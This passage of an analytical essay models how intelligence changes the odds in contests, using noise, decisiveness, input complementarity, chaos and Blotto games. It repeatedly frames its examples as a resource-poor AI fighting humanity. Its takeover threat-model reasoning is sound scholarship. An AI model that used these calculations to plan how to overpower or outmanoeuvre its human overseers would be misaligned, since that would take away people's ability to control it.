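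Risk-taking is easy to measure in weightlifting because athletes announce the weight they will attempt. Genakos and Pagliero, in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that those just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. An earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, found that risk-taking increased from first place down to sixth and then decreased, although on a simple reading of the sign rule the athletes at the bottom should take the most risk. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* found no extra risk-taking by professional teams that had fallen behind.

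An experiment framed as an AI race weakly supports the theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was 50% faster but increased their risk of a setback. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but this finding was exploratory and came after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. In the regressions, being ahead reduced unsafe choices after a round in which both players had chosen safely, but the effect was significant in only one of the two full specifications (p = 0.048 and p = 0.11). Because unsafe development was also faster, choosing it was partly a decision to speed up and only partly a gamble.

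These studies are about people, and an AI might follow the rule more closely than a fund manager does. But they give reason to doubt that a human organization would choose its level of risk well. In either case, intelligence in this model looks more like control over noise than low noise, because a side gambles when it is behind and plays safe when it is ahead. Greater intelligence may even be inherently noisier. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, gives the example of a product developer whose performance is likely to vary more because they are better at thinking outside the box.

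### Errors that only subtract

The claim that removing errors hurts an underdog depends on how errors affect performance. The formula treats errors as symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so they are as likely to double performance as to halve it. But mistakes such as misreading a map or dropping a minus sign nearly always lower performance, so removing them should raise average performance as well as reduce its spread.

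One way to allow for this is to change what stays fixed when σ changes. The original formula is median-preserving: A's typical performance equals its resources whatever its σ, so cutting σA from 1 to 0 lowers its average performance by 39 percent. That is a strange thing for a reduction in errors to do. A mean-preserving version keeps the average equal to resources, and the median then falls below it by a factor of exp(−σ²/2). The probability becomes

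probability that A wins = Φ((ln ρ + (σB² − σA²)/2) / √(σA² + σB²))

With equal resources and a σ of 1 on both sides, A wins half the time. If σA falls to zero, A wins with probability Φ(0.5), or 69 percent. Steadiness is now an advantage in an even contest, because a few very strong performances raise B's average and B usually performs below it.

The advantage is modest, however. A perfectly steady A breaks even when ln ρ = −0.5, a resource ratio of about 0.61. In the running case its chance is 3.6 percent, less than the 5.2 percent it had when it was as erratic as B. With these numbers, steadiness helps A only if it has more than about 18 percent of B's resources. Below that, A loses more by giving up its occasional very good performances than it gains from a better typical one.

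Once σA is zero, A has no errors left to remove, and only B's noise can change the break-even ratio further. The ratio is then exp(−σB²/2), which is B's median performance divided by its average. For A to break even with a tenth of B's resources, σB would have to be about 2.15, which means B's median performance would be a tenth of its average.

If errors can only reduce what a side achieves, the same limit holds whatever the shape of the noise. Suppose each side's resources set the most it could achieve, mistakes waste some fraction of that, and A makes no mistakes. A then wins exactly when B's mistakes leave B with less than a fraction ρ of its potential, so the amount B loses to errors limits how much A can gain by avoiding them. To win the running case half the time, A needs an opponent that wastes more than 90 percent of its potential in half of all contests.

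That ceiling can be high. Consider a task of 22 steps in which one wrong step ruins the attempt. If B gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes 0.9^22 of its attempts, or just under 10 percent. An A that never errs would complete as many tasks as B with a tenth as many attempts, so its freedom from error would be worth an effort multiplier of ten. But B can lower the ceiling without becoming as intelligent as A. If B introduces checks that raise its success rate to 99 percent per step, it completes 80 percent of its attempts, and A's multiplier shrinks to 1.25. (The checks would use some of B's resources, so the true figure would be a little higher.)

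Removing errors of this kind is therefore an effort multiplier with a maximum. The maximum depends on how badly the other side performs, which a modeller can estimate from human organizations without knowing anything about superintelligence. An unlimited multiplier needs another source, such as ideas that B would not have had even at its best.

### Separate exponents and the problem of units

The ratio form seems to offer a quicker way to model a steadier A. Less noise on both sides means a higher r, so a modeller might give A a higher exponent than B:

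odds of A winning = (A's effort)^rA / (B's effort)^rB

Suppose A has 10 soldiers and an exponent of 2, and B has 100 soldiers and an exponent of 1. The odds are 10²/100 = 1, so A wins 50 percent of the time. Counting the same soldiers in squads of ten lowers A's chance of winning to 9 percent, because A has 1 squad, B has 10, and the odds are 1²/10 = 0.1. Counting them in half-sections of five gives A 2 units and B 20, and A wins 17 percent of the time.

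Multiplying both efforts by k multiplies the odds by k^(rA − rB), so unequal exponents break Riis and Clark's condition that scaling everyone's effort must not change the odds. Jia and colleagues suspect that the ratio form is popular because it meets this condition. With separate exponents, an author can reach any conclusion by choosing the units, and may not notice doing so.

The mistake comes from treating r as a property of each side. In Jia's derivation, the odds reduce to a ratio of weights only because both sides have the same r. If A's luck has an r of 2 and B's has an r of 1, the modeller has to integrate over the two distributions to find the probability. With the medians of the luck held equal, A's probability of winning in the running case is 2.7 percent, whether the modeller counts in soldiers or in squads. This is lower than the 9.1 percent A has when both exponents are 1, as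 the sign rule predicts for an underdog that becomes steadier. When the modeller counts in soldiers, the shortcut gets both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

Separate exponents could still be right if A's effort has stronger returns to scale than B's, but a low error rate is not evidence of that. A thousand copies of an AI might coordinate better than a thousand people, while ten copies coordinate no better than ten people. The modeller then has to specify a natural unit, such as the team size at which the two are equally effective, and accept that A's advantage changes with the size of the contest.

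### Better information

Many errors come from not knowing something, so better information is probably the most natural way for a side to make fewer of them. The neutral-noise model then implies that knowing more lowers an underdog's chance of winning. This can't be right if the opponent doesn't react, because the underdog could ignore the information and act as it would have without it. Wärneryd (2010), in *Informational Aspects of Conflict*, notes that information always helps a single decision maker but can hurt in a contest, because others may exploit it. In his example, two firms choose their output one after the other. The second firm knows what the first has chosen, but it earns less than it would if they chose at the same time, because the first firm can count on it to adapt.

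Wärneryd also worked out a more surprising case, in which the better-informed side is less likely to win. In *Information in conflicts* (2003), two players compete for a prize worth the same to both. One knows its value, and the other knows only the probability of each possible value. Each player decides how much to spend and doesn't get it back, win or lose.

Suppose that the prize is equally likely to be worth 100 or 400 and that r = 1. The formulas in Wärneryd's 2010 chapter then give these results:

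| | Prize worth 100 | Prize worth 400 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed side spends | 56.25 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| Informed side spends | 18.75 | 93.75 | 56.25 |
| Uninformed side's chance of winning | 75% | 37.5% | 56.25% |

Both sides spend the same on average, but the uninformed side spends the same amount every time, while the informed side spends more when the prize is valuable. The informed side wins less than 44 percent of the contests, but it wins the prize of 400 more than half the time, so after subtracting what it spends, it gains 81 on average, compared with 56 for its opponent. In an extreme version, where the prize is nearly always worth very little and occasionally worth a great deal, the informed side hardly ever competes and the uninformed side wins almost every time.

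Aiche, Einy and colleagues (2017), in *Information in Tullock Contests*, extended the result from a fully informed player to any player that knows more than its opponent, provided that r = 1 and both sides always spend something. The better-informed player wins no more often than its opponent and earns at least as much. With more than two players, the better-informed player can win more often. In one of their examples, an informed player facing seven uninformed players wins 13.1 percent of the time, against 12.4 percent for each of the others. Wärneryd (2013), in *Common-value contests with asymmetric information*, shows that when luck plays no part and the higher spender always wins, the informed and uninformed sides win equally often.

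This result holds only if spending responds to information. If both sides' resources were already committed, knowing the value of the prize would not change anyone's chance of winning. The result also concerns knowledge of what the prize is worth, not of how to fight better. It therefore gives no reason to expect a well-informed AI to lose a conflict where the stakes are plain and both sides are using everything they have. It is more useful as a warning against judging a side by its win rate, since a side that knows which contests matter can lose most contests and still end up with most of the value.

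## Intelligence as greater decisiveness for both sides

Decisiveness, r, is a property of the whole contest, whereas an effort multiplier or a low error rate belongs to one side. If intelligence works by raising r, it therefore changes both sides' chances at once. The formula is the plain ratio form, odds = ρ^r, with a larger r. The break-even resource ratio stays at 1, because 1 raised to any power is 1. In the running case, where A has a tenth of B's resources, A's chance falls from 9.1 percent at r = 1 to 1 percent at r = 2 and 0.1 percent at r = 3. If A has ten times B's resources instead, its chance rises from 91 percent to 99 and 99.9 percent.

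In this model, intelligence favours the side with more resources, so a superhuman AI that starts with fewer resources than its opponent is worse off for being intelligent, and one that starts with more is safer. This is odd for a lone AI facing a larger opponent, because an intelligent side has no reason to make its own defeat more certain. The model makes more sense when intelligence affects the whole contest, for example because both sides have AI advisers that catch their mistakes, or because an AI judges the entries.

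### When the larger effort always wins

As r goes to infinity, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, named after an auction in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the prize. In that limit, a side with 99 units always loses to a side with 100, because ρ^r goes to zero for any ρ below 1, and luck matters only in an exact tie.

A contest approaches the limit faster when the sides are more unequal. The weaker side's chance falls to 1 percent when r is about 2 if that side has a tenth of its opponent's resources, 6.6 if it has half, and 44 if it has nine tenths.

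Contests reach the limit at a lower r when the sides choose how much to spend. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that once r reaches 2, equally matched contestants spend as much in total, on average, as the prize is worth, as in an all-pay auction. Ewerhart (2017), in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, gives conditions under which a contest with a little noise has the same payoffs and total spending as the auction. But when resources are fixed, r = 2 doesn't make the outcome nearly certain, because a side with half its opponent's resources still wins 20 percent of the time.

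### More rounds and better measurement

One way to raise r is to play more rounds. Suppose the rounds are independent and whoever wins most of them takes the prize. If A has a 55 percent chance of winning each round, it has an 84 percent chance of winning a best-of-101 series. If its chance in each round is 45 percent, its chance of winning the series falls to 16 percent. When single rounds are nearly even, a series of n rounds multiplies r by about 0.8 × √n, which is about 8 for 101 rounds. Doubling r therefore takes four times as many rounds.

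In the running case with r = 1, A wins 9.1 percent of single rounds, 2.3 percent of best-of-three series and 0.65 percent of best-of-five series. A single contest would need an r of 2.2 to give A the same chance of winning as the best-of-five series. Intelligent players could add such rounds without changing the rules by breaking one big gamble into many small decisions, as when a general replaces a single assault with a long campaign.

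Playing more rounds can make up for noise in each one, as professional sport shows. According to *Randomness in Competitions* (2012), the weaker team wins 44 percent of games in Major League Baseball and 37 percent in the National Football League. But a baseball season has 162 games and a football season only 16, and the best team finishes with the best record about equally often, 31 percent of the time in baseball and 30 percent in football. Basketball has the same upset rate as football but an 80-game season, and its best team finishes with the best record 45 percent of the time.

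The estimates of team strength in *How often does the best team win?* (2017) allow a similar comparison. A team one standard deviation above average beats an average team in 54.5 percent of baseball games and 66 percent of basketball games. Over a best-of-seven series, the basketball team's chance rises to 81 percent. The baseball team would need a best of about 97 to do as well. (This doesn't prove that a basketball game has a higher r, because basketball teams also differ more in strength.)

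In poker, skill takes much longer to show. Using simulations, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) found in *Beyond Chance?* that skill dominates chance over 1,500 or more hands. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) explain in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games* that this means a player from the top 1 percent has at least a 75 percent chance of being ahead of one from the bottom 1 percent after about 1,500 hands. According to Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker*, skill prevails after about a hundred games between two players one standard deviation apart. If that figure uses the same 75 percent criterion, the better player wins only about 53 percent of single games.

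All this assumes that one round doesn't affect the next. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses contests in which both sides decide before each battle how hard to fight. A side that wins early, perhaps by luck, discourages its rival. In a long tug-of-war, the leader's chance of winning the next battle approaches certainty as its lead grows, even when the finish is far away. Extra rounds then preserve the effect of early luck instead of averaging it out, so a long war may be no more decisive, in the sense of r, than a short one.

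Better measurement also raises r. As Jia and colleagues point out, most contests reward measured performance, and measurements have errors of their own. If luck in the normal model has a σ of 1 on each side and a judge's errors add another σ of 1 to each, the total σ on each side is 1.41, and A wins the running case 12.5 percent of the time. With four independent judges whose scores count equally, A's chance falls to 7.3 percent, and with a perfect judge it falls to 5.2 percent. An AI that graded grant applications more accurately than people do would therefore reduce weak applicants' chances, even if it treated everyone identically.

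### Noise that nobody can remove

Some luck comes from the environment, such as the weather on the day of a battle, and neither side can remove it. It matters only if it affects the two sides differently. For example, a drought that halves both harvests leaves their ratio unchanged.

Let η (eta) be the spread of each side's environmental luck, measured like σ, and suppose that it stays the same for the whole contest. Playing n rounds and averaging the logarithms of performance divides the ordinary variance by n but leaves the environmental variance alone. Since r is about 1.28 divided by the total spread,

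r ≈ 1.28 / √(σ²/n + η²)

r can't rise above 1.28/η, however many rounds the sides play and however small they make σ. The table shows A's chances in the running example when σ = 1 and η = 0.5.

| Rounds | r without environmental noise | r with it | A's chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.15 | 7.3% |
| 4 | 2.57 | 1.81 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 12.8 | 2.52 | 0.07% |
| No limit | infinite | 2.57 | 0.06% |

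The environment supplies only a fifth of the variance in a single round and hardly affects the result, but it supplies nearly all of the variance after a hundred rounds. As the contestants become more intelligent, a larger share of the remaining luck comes from things that intelligence can't change.

A cap on r still lets a side get as close to certainty as it likes by increasing its effective effort. Pure chance can impose a stricter limit. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, treat a contest as a mixture in which a coin toss picks the winner with probability α and skill decides the rest. With the ratio form for the skill part,

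probability that A wins = α/2 + (1 − α) × ρ^r/(1 + ρ^r)

If α = 0.2, A's chance in the running example is 17 percent at r = 1, and it never falls below 10 percent however high r goes. The stronger side cannot win more than 90 percent of the time, even with an infinite multiplier.

Jerdee and Newman fitted a version of this model to 15 data sets. They found little evidence of an α above zero in sports and games, but strong evidence of one in many social hierarchies. For captive mice, for example, the fitted curve is steep but levels off well short of certainty. The result for games is weak evidence that they have no such ceiling, because most games pair players of similar strength, and in those contests a high α looks much like a low r. An analyst would need data from lopsided contests to tell the two apart.

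Duersch and colleagues replaced a share of the results in a large chess database with coin tosses, and found that poker involves about as much skill as chess with three-quarters of its results replaced. If poker were that mixture, α would be 0.75 and a perfect player would win only 62.5 percent of single games. But the same player would win 99.5 percent of best-of-101 series, because every game has a new coin toss. A ceiling on each round limits the whole contest only if the same luck carries over from round to round.

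### Decisiveness combined with a multiplier

Raising r alone can only amplify existing differences between the two sides. If A also has an effort multiplier m, its odds are (mρ)^r, and a higher r can greatly help A if m is above the break-even value (10 in the running case) or greatly hurt it if m is below.

| m | r = 1 | r = 5 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44% | 25% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
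| 12.5 | 56% | 75% | 98.9% |

The AIs in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of less than 1.6. At r = 1, that difference changes A's chance of winning by 12 percentage points. At r = 20, A is almost certain to lose in one row and almost certain to win in the other.

A decisive contest can still be hard to forecast, because nobody knows the multiplier of a superhuman AI to within a factor of 1.6. As r grows without limit, A's overall chance in the running case approaches the forecaster's probability that m is above 10. Greater decisiveness reduces the forecaster's uncertainty about luck but not about m. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence must win because war is a highly decisive contest still has to show that its effective effort is larger than its opponent's.

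Intelligence might also raise m and r together. Suppose one improvement raises m from 1 to 5 and r from 1 to 3. A's chance in the running case goes from 9 to 11 percent, although the higher multiplier alone would have raised it to 33 percent. If a second improvement then raises m to 20 and leaves r at 3, A's chance rises to 89 percent. Someone who watched only the results would see almost no progress and then a sudden reversal, even though the first improvement multiplied A's effective effort by five and the second only by four.

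### Does a chaotic world limit a superintelligence?

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. *You can't predict a game of pinball*, by the research group AI Impacts, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom is as large as the disks. Even a millionfold gain in measurement precision would extend the forecast by fewer than nine bounces.

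In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue from such cases that some abilities have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome, and that intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic systems. The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* goes much further and concludes that the physical limits on prediction rule out a runaway AI.

Those limits are not always clear. The usual example is weather, where the theoretical limit on forecasts is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports starting conditions from which GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, makes useful forecasts for up to 27.5 days. The search for these conditions relied on the weather that followed, so the result shows only that they exist. They also helped a second model much less, so some of the gain probably came from correcting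 GraphCast's own errors. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), which also uses GraphCast, limits its conclusions to large weather systems because the model's grid is too coarse for smaller ones. According to the theory, fast-growing errors at small scales cause the two-week limit, so results like these leave the limit in doubt but do not refute it.

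Even if the limits on prediction are real, it's unclear which side they protect. Suppose that chaos holds r at 1 in a contest where it would otherwise be 3, and that side A, which has a tenth of the resources, is an AI fighting humanity.

| AI's multiplier | AI's chance at r = 3 | AI's chance at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 91% |

If m = 1, chaos makes the AI about ninety times as likely to win. If m = 100, chaos raises humanity's chance from 0.1 percent to 9 percent. A cap on r moves both sides' chances of winning towards 50 percent, so it helps whichever side has less effective effort, though even a very low cap can't make that side the favourite. The weaker side is humanity only if the AI's intelligence has already more than made up for its lack of resources, and someone who finds chaos reassuring would hope to rule that out.

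The argument is stronger as a claim about m, the AI's multiplier, which is closer to what Heninger and Johnson say about diminishing returns. If chaos kept m below 5, a tenfold advantage in resources would keep humanity the favourite, and a higher r would make it safer still. Claims that human forecasting or persuasion is already near its ceiling are also claims about m. But chaos theory alone doesn't establish whether the limit on m is 5 or 5,000. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concedes that intelligence gives some advantage even under chaos. It says a related argument, that humans with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, shows that the gap in skill may be smaller than expected, not that it is close to zero.

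*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument would also show that humans can't plan. People manage by finding the predictable parts of the world, and according to the essay, there is no reason to think they have found nearly all of them. A capable system could also avoid chaos or suppress it. For instance, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argues that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. AI Impacts allows that even in pinball, an AI could beat a person by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the board.

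Frequent correction also weakens the cap on r. AI Impacts notes that controlling the weather would take daily adjustments, because errors keep growing. A side that can adjust every day is in effect playing many short rounds, each within the range of its forecasts, and most of the bad luck in one round need not carry over to the next. If a side has to commit everything to one battle in a storm, it can't make these corrections, and the cap on r applies in full to both sides.

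## Intelligence as better allocation of inputs

Most effort takes several inputs, and a more intelligent side might win more often just because it chooses a better mix of them. To model this, we have to specify the production function that turns inputs into effort. The earlier models left out this step by treating effective effort as resources times a number.

Suppose that a side produces effective effort from equipment, K, and labour, L, and that a unit of either costs the same:

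effective effort = √(K × L)

A side with a budget of 100 that spends 50 on equipment and 50 on labour gets √(50 × 50) = 50. If it spends 90 on equipment and 10 on labour, it gets only √(90 × 10) = 30, because it has too few people to use the machines well. No split does better than the even one. For any given budget, a side that always finds the even split therefore has the equivalent of an effort multiplier of 1.67 over a rival that splits 90/10.

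In the running case, A has a budget of 10 and B has 100. If both split evenly, A has 5 units of effective effort against B's 50 and wins 9.1 percent of the time at r = 1. If B instead splits 90/10, B's effective effort falls to 30 and A's chance of winning rises to 14.3 percent.

### The rival's waste sets the limit

B's waste limits how much A can gain, as it does when errors only subtract. A's multiplier is the most B could have produced divided by what B actually produced.

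| B's split | B's effective effort | A's multiplier | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 60/40 | 49 | 1.02 | 9.3% |
| 70/30 | 46 | 1.09 | 9.8% |
| 80/20 | 40 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 90/10 | 30 | 1.67 | 14% |
| 99/1 | 10 | 5.0 | 33% |

A 70/30 split is a fairly crude mistake, but it reduces B's effort by only 8 percent. A would match B only if B put about 99.75 percent of its budget into one input.

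A bad split reduces effective effort more when the inputs have to come in fixed proportions, such as one driver for each truck. Effective effort is then the smaller of K and L, so a 90/10 split yields 10 instead of 50. A's perfect allocation is now worth a multiplier of 5, and its chance of winning is 33 percent. But B can still recover the whole loss by correcting its split, which it may be able to do by copying A's.

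With a fixed amount of computing power, AI developers have to choose between a bigger model and more training data. Correcting the balance between the two is a gain that the field can make only once, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists it among the easy gains that AI research has already used up.

All this assumes both sides know about the same inputs. If A discovers a useful third input that B doesn't know about, A has a better production function as well as a better split, and A's advantage is no longer limited to what B wastes through a poor split.

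### When intelligence is itself an input

Intelligence could also be one of the inputs to effort. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model the whole economy this way. They argue that physical capabilities let us affect the world and intelligence lets us do it well, so each depends on the other. In Penn Today, Kording gives the example of restacking books on a table. A more intelligent person could probably do it faster, but moving books by hand takes a certain minimum time.

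Their model uses a constant-elasticity function. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machines, a producer trying to keep costs down raises its ratio of machines to labour by s percent. Inputs with s below 1 are complements, and inputs with s above 1 are substitutes. Write P for physical inputs and I for intelligence, and give them equal weight:

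effective effort = [½P^((s−1)/s) + ½I^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

With s = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2/(1/P + 1/I), and with s = 2 it becomes ((√P + √I)/2)². As s approaches 1, it converges to √(P × I), the function from the beginning of this section.

Suppose A has 10 units of each input and B has 100 of each, so A's chance is the usual 9.1 percent at r = 1. The table shows how that chance changes when only A's intelligence input grows.

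| A's intelligence input | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 24% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 16.5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 16.7% | 76% | 96% |
| No limit | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |

With s = 0.5, the first tenfold increase in intelligence raises A's effective effort from 10 to 18. Further increases add little, and effective effort can never exceed 20. With s = 2, three successive tenfold increases raise it from 10 to 43, 303 and 2,661.

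If intelligence and physical inputs are complements, there is always a limit to how much intelligence alone can raise effective effort, but the limit can be very high. With equal weights, and with A starting with equal amounts of both inputs, unlimited intelligence multiplies effective effort by at most 2^(s/(1−s)). This limit is 2 if s = 0.5 and 16 if s = 0.8. With s = 0.8, A's chance could in principle reach 62 percent, though A would need about 4,000 times its original intelligence to reach even 50 percent. Showing that the inputs are complements therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence with few physical resources would lose.

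Kording and Marinescu take their elasticity from estimates of how well capital and labour replace each other in manufacturing, which is a reasonable placeholder but not a direct measurement of the elasticity they need. Their other evidence is indirect. They report that research productivity falls by 8 to 10 percent a year, that information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth, and that generative AI saved American workers about 1.4 percent of their time in 2024. Falling research productivity could equally mean that the remaining ideas are harder to find, and the time savings come from early chatbots.

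### An elasticity estimated from AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity directly for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how the ratio of research computing power to staff changed with their relative prices.

The estimate depends almost entirely on what counts as an input. When the inputs are researchers and raw computing power, the estimated elasticity of substitution is s = 2.58, so they are good substitutes. The estimate falls to −0.10 when raw computing power is replaced by the number of experiments a firm can run on models close to the size of the largest current ones. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that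 extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of an experiment at the frontier rose faster than wages.

If these elasticities applied to the running case, a hundredfold increase in A's intelligence input would leave A's chance of winning at 9.1 percent with s = 0 and raise it to 78 percent with s = 2.58. The data are insufficient to determine which estimate is closer, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm's research computing power was a third of its training computing power in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate.

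The ceiling also rises if A can increase its physical inputs. If intelligence becomes nearly free, A can spend on physical inputs the 10 units it used to spend on thinking. With s = 0.5, that doubles its maximum effective effort from 20 to 40 and raises its chance of winning to 29 percent. In a long contest, A might also earn money and buy more physical inputs. The argument that intelligence saturates is therefore stronger for a short conflict than for a long rivalry.

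An AI might instead use its intelligence to become more intelligent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly estimate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, makes AI research about 9 percent more productive. In their model, this productivity gain would have to be at least 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating without more people or hardware. They find that the 9 percent figure has been rising, so they don't rule out such an acceleration soon. But even a very large increase in I would only move A down the rows of the table. If s is 0.5 and A's physical inputs stay fixed, A still wins at most 16.7 percent of the time.

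### AI that helps with only one kind of work

So far only A has had the extra intelligence. In *Performance Manipulation*, which divides effort into creative and mechanical work, all contestants have the same AI but differ in their own ability. More able contestants get more from an extra hour of creative work, but ability makes no difference to mechanical work, the only kind that AI improves. Expected performance is the sum of the two outputs, so one can fully replace the other.

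The model predicts three regimes. When AI is weak, everyone does some creative work, and more able contestants reliably perform better. When AI is strong enough, nobody does creative work because an hour of mechanical work always adds more to performance. Everyone then performs equally well on average, so ability can't be inferred from the results. In between, the less able contestants perform equally well on average, while the most able still perform better.

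Competition also changes the mix of mechanical and creative work. When people compete for a prize as well as working for the direct value of their output, the least able do more mechanical work but no more creative work, while many abler contestants do more of both. When AI has made the task easier, the remedy in the model is to give a larger share of the rewards to the top ranks, which draws more people into creative work.

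The result depends heavily on the assumption that creative and mechanical output add together. Suppose A's creative output is 10, B's is 1, and r = 1. With creative output alone, A wins 91 percent of the time. If AI lets each side add 90 units of mechanical output, A has 100 against 91 and wins 52 percent of the time, even before either side cuts back on creative work. If the outputs are instead complements, and effective effort is the square root of their product, equal mechanical output cancels out and A wins 76 percent of the time however good the AI is.

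The evidence comes from 28 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle between 2010 and 2021. The researchers had a language model read the code that contestants shared and count the creative and mechanical techniques in it. Within the same competition, expert coders used about 0.4 more creative techniques than other contestants, who averaged about 0.9, but the two groups did not clearly differ in mechanical techniques. The experts also scored 3.6 percentage points higher.

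This supports the model's picture of a world with weak AI. The competitions all predate ChatGPT, so they can't test the prediction that strong AI makes ability invisible. The measurement is also shaky, since a more capable language model agreed with only 63 percent of the techniques that the first one had labelled creative. (The researchers used the better model's verdict where the two disagreed.)

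The assumption that AI does not affect creative work may not last either. In the model, creative work includes developing new algorithmic frameworks, and Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys and benchmarks suggesting that AI systems are increasingly useful for finding algorithmic improvements.

### Several fronts at once

Allocation matters much more when the contest has several fronts and each side can respond to the other's weaknesses. The standard model is the Colonel Blotto game, which dates from 1921. Two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it.

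Suppose B spreads 100 units evenly over ten fronts, and A can see this before it moves. In a majority contest, A has to put just over 10 units on each of six fronts, or just over 60 in total, so the break-even ratio is about 0.6. In a breakthrough contest, where winning one front is enough, as it may be for a burglar or a hacker, A needs just over 10 units and the ratio is about 0.1. With 10.1 units, A would win the breakthrough contest every time, whereas the plain ratio form with r = 1 would give it a 9 percent chance.

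A can do this without superintelligence, because it only needs to see B's positions, move second and do simple arithmetic. Anyone who credits the victory to A's intelligence should therefore explain how that intelligence enabled A to see B's positions.

B can remove most of the advantage by hiding its allocation and choosing it at random. In the breakthrough contest, B can put 10.2 units on each of nine fronts and the remaining 8.2 on a tenth chosen at random. A has 10.1 units, so it can't overpower any of the nine, and it has enough for only one attack that would beat 8.2. It has to guess which front is weak, so its chance of winning falls from 100 percent to 10 percent.

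In the majority contest, B can pair up the ten fronts at random. For each pair it draws a number x between 0 and 20, then puts x units on one front and 20 − x on the other. The total is always 100, but any one front is equally likely to hold anything from 0 to 20 units. With 60 units, A now wins at most three fronts on average. A needs six fronts for a majority, so it has to win both fronts in at least one of the five pairs. With just over 60 units, its best plan wins the contest about 1 percent of the time.

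A can't get around this defence by being more intelligent, because no one can predict a fair lottery. But the defence works only if B keeps the result secret, knows where all the fronts are and has enough resources. If there were an eleventh front that B didn't know about, A could take it with almost nothing. In the breakthrough contest, if A has 16.7 units and puts them all on a random front, B can match that force on at most five of the ten fronts, so A wins at least half the time.

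Hiding an allocation helps because the larger force always wins its battlefield. Suppose instead that each front is a separate ratio-form contest with r = 1, and that luck on one front is independent of luck on the others. A's best plan is then to put one of its 10 units on each front, against 10 of B's. It wins each front only 9.1 percent of the time, but its chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − (10/11)^10, or 61 percent. Even splits are best for both sides here, so B gains nothing from secrecy. A is the favourite with a tenth of the resources entirely because one breakthrough decides the contest, not because it is more intelligent.

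### How far ahead people think

Arad and Rubinstein, in *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, ran an online Blotto tournament. The 6,533 players were 4,605 students in game theory classes in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of an Israeli business newspaper. Each player divided 120 troops among six battlefields once, and that division was used against every other player in the same group. A player's score was the average number of battlefields won. A tied battlefield counted as a loss for both players, which *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) notes is different from the standard theory.

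The game has about 250 million possible deployments, too many for anyone to compare. Arad and Rubinstein proposed that players think about features of a deployment instead, such as how many fields to reinforce with more than 20 troops. The obvious starting point is 20 troops on every field. One step of reasoning leads to 24 troops on five fields, which wins five fields against the even split. A second step leads to 30 troops on four fields, which beats the players who stopped at one step.

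| Fields reinforced | Steps of reasoning | Share of students | Students' average score | Readers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 2.24 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 1 | 8% | 3.15 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 2 | 26% | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| 3 | unclear | 22% | 2.95 | 2.89 |
| 2 | none identified | 19% | 2.59 | 2.54 |
| 1 | none identified | 12% | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Nearly all the gain came from the first step. The second step helped the readers a little and the students not at all. Reinforcing only three fields did slightly worse because it gave up easy wins against people who hadn't thought as far.

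The labels are an interpretation, since the scores don't show what anyone was thinking. But the readers had also played a simpler game that tests the same kind of reasoning, and those who reasoned one to three steps ahead in it were more likely to do so in Blotto. In *Multi-dimensional reasoning in competitive resource allocation games*, Arad and Penczynski later had teams of two discuss their moves in writing and found that the vast majority of players did think in terms of features.

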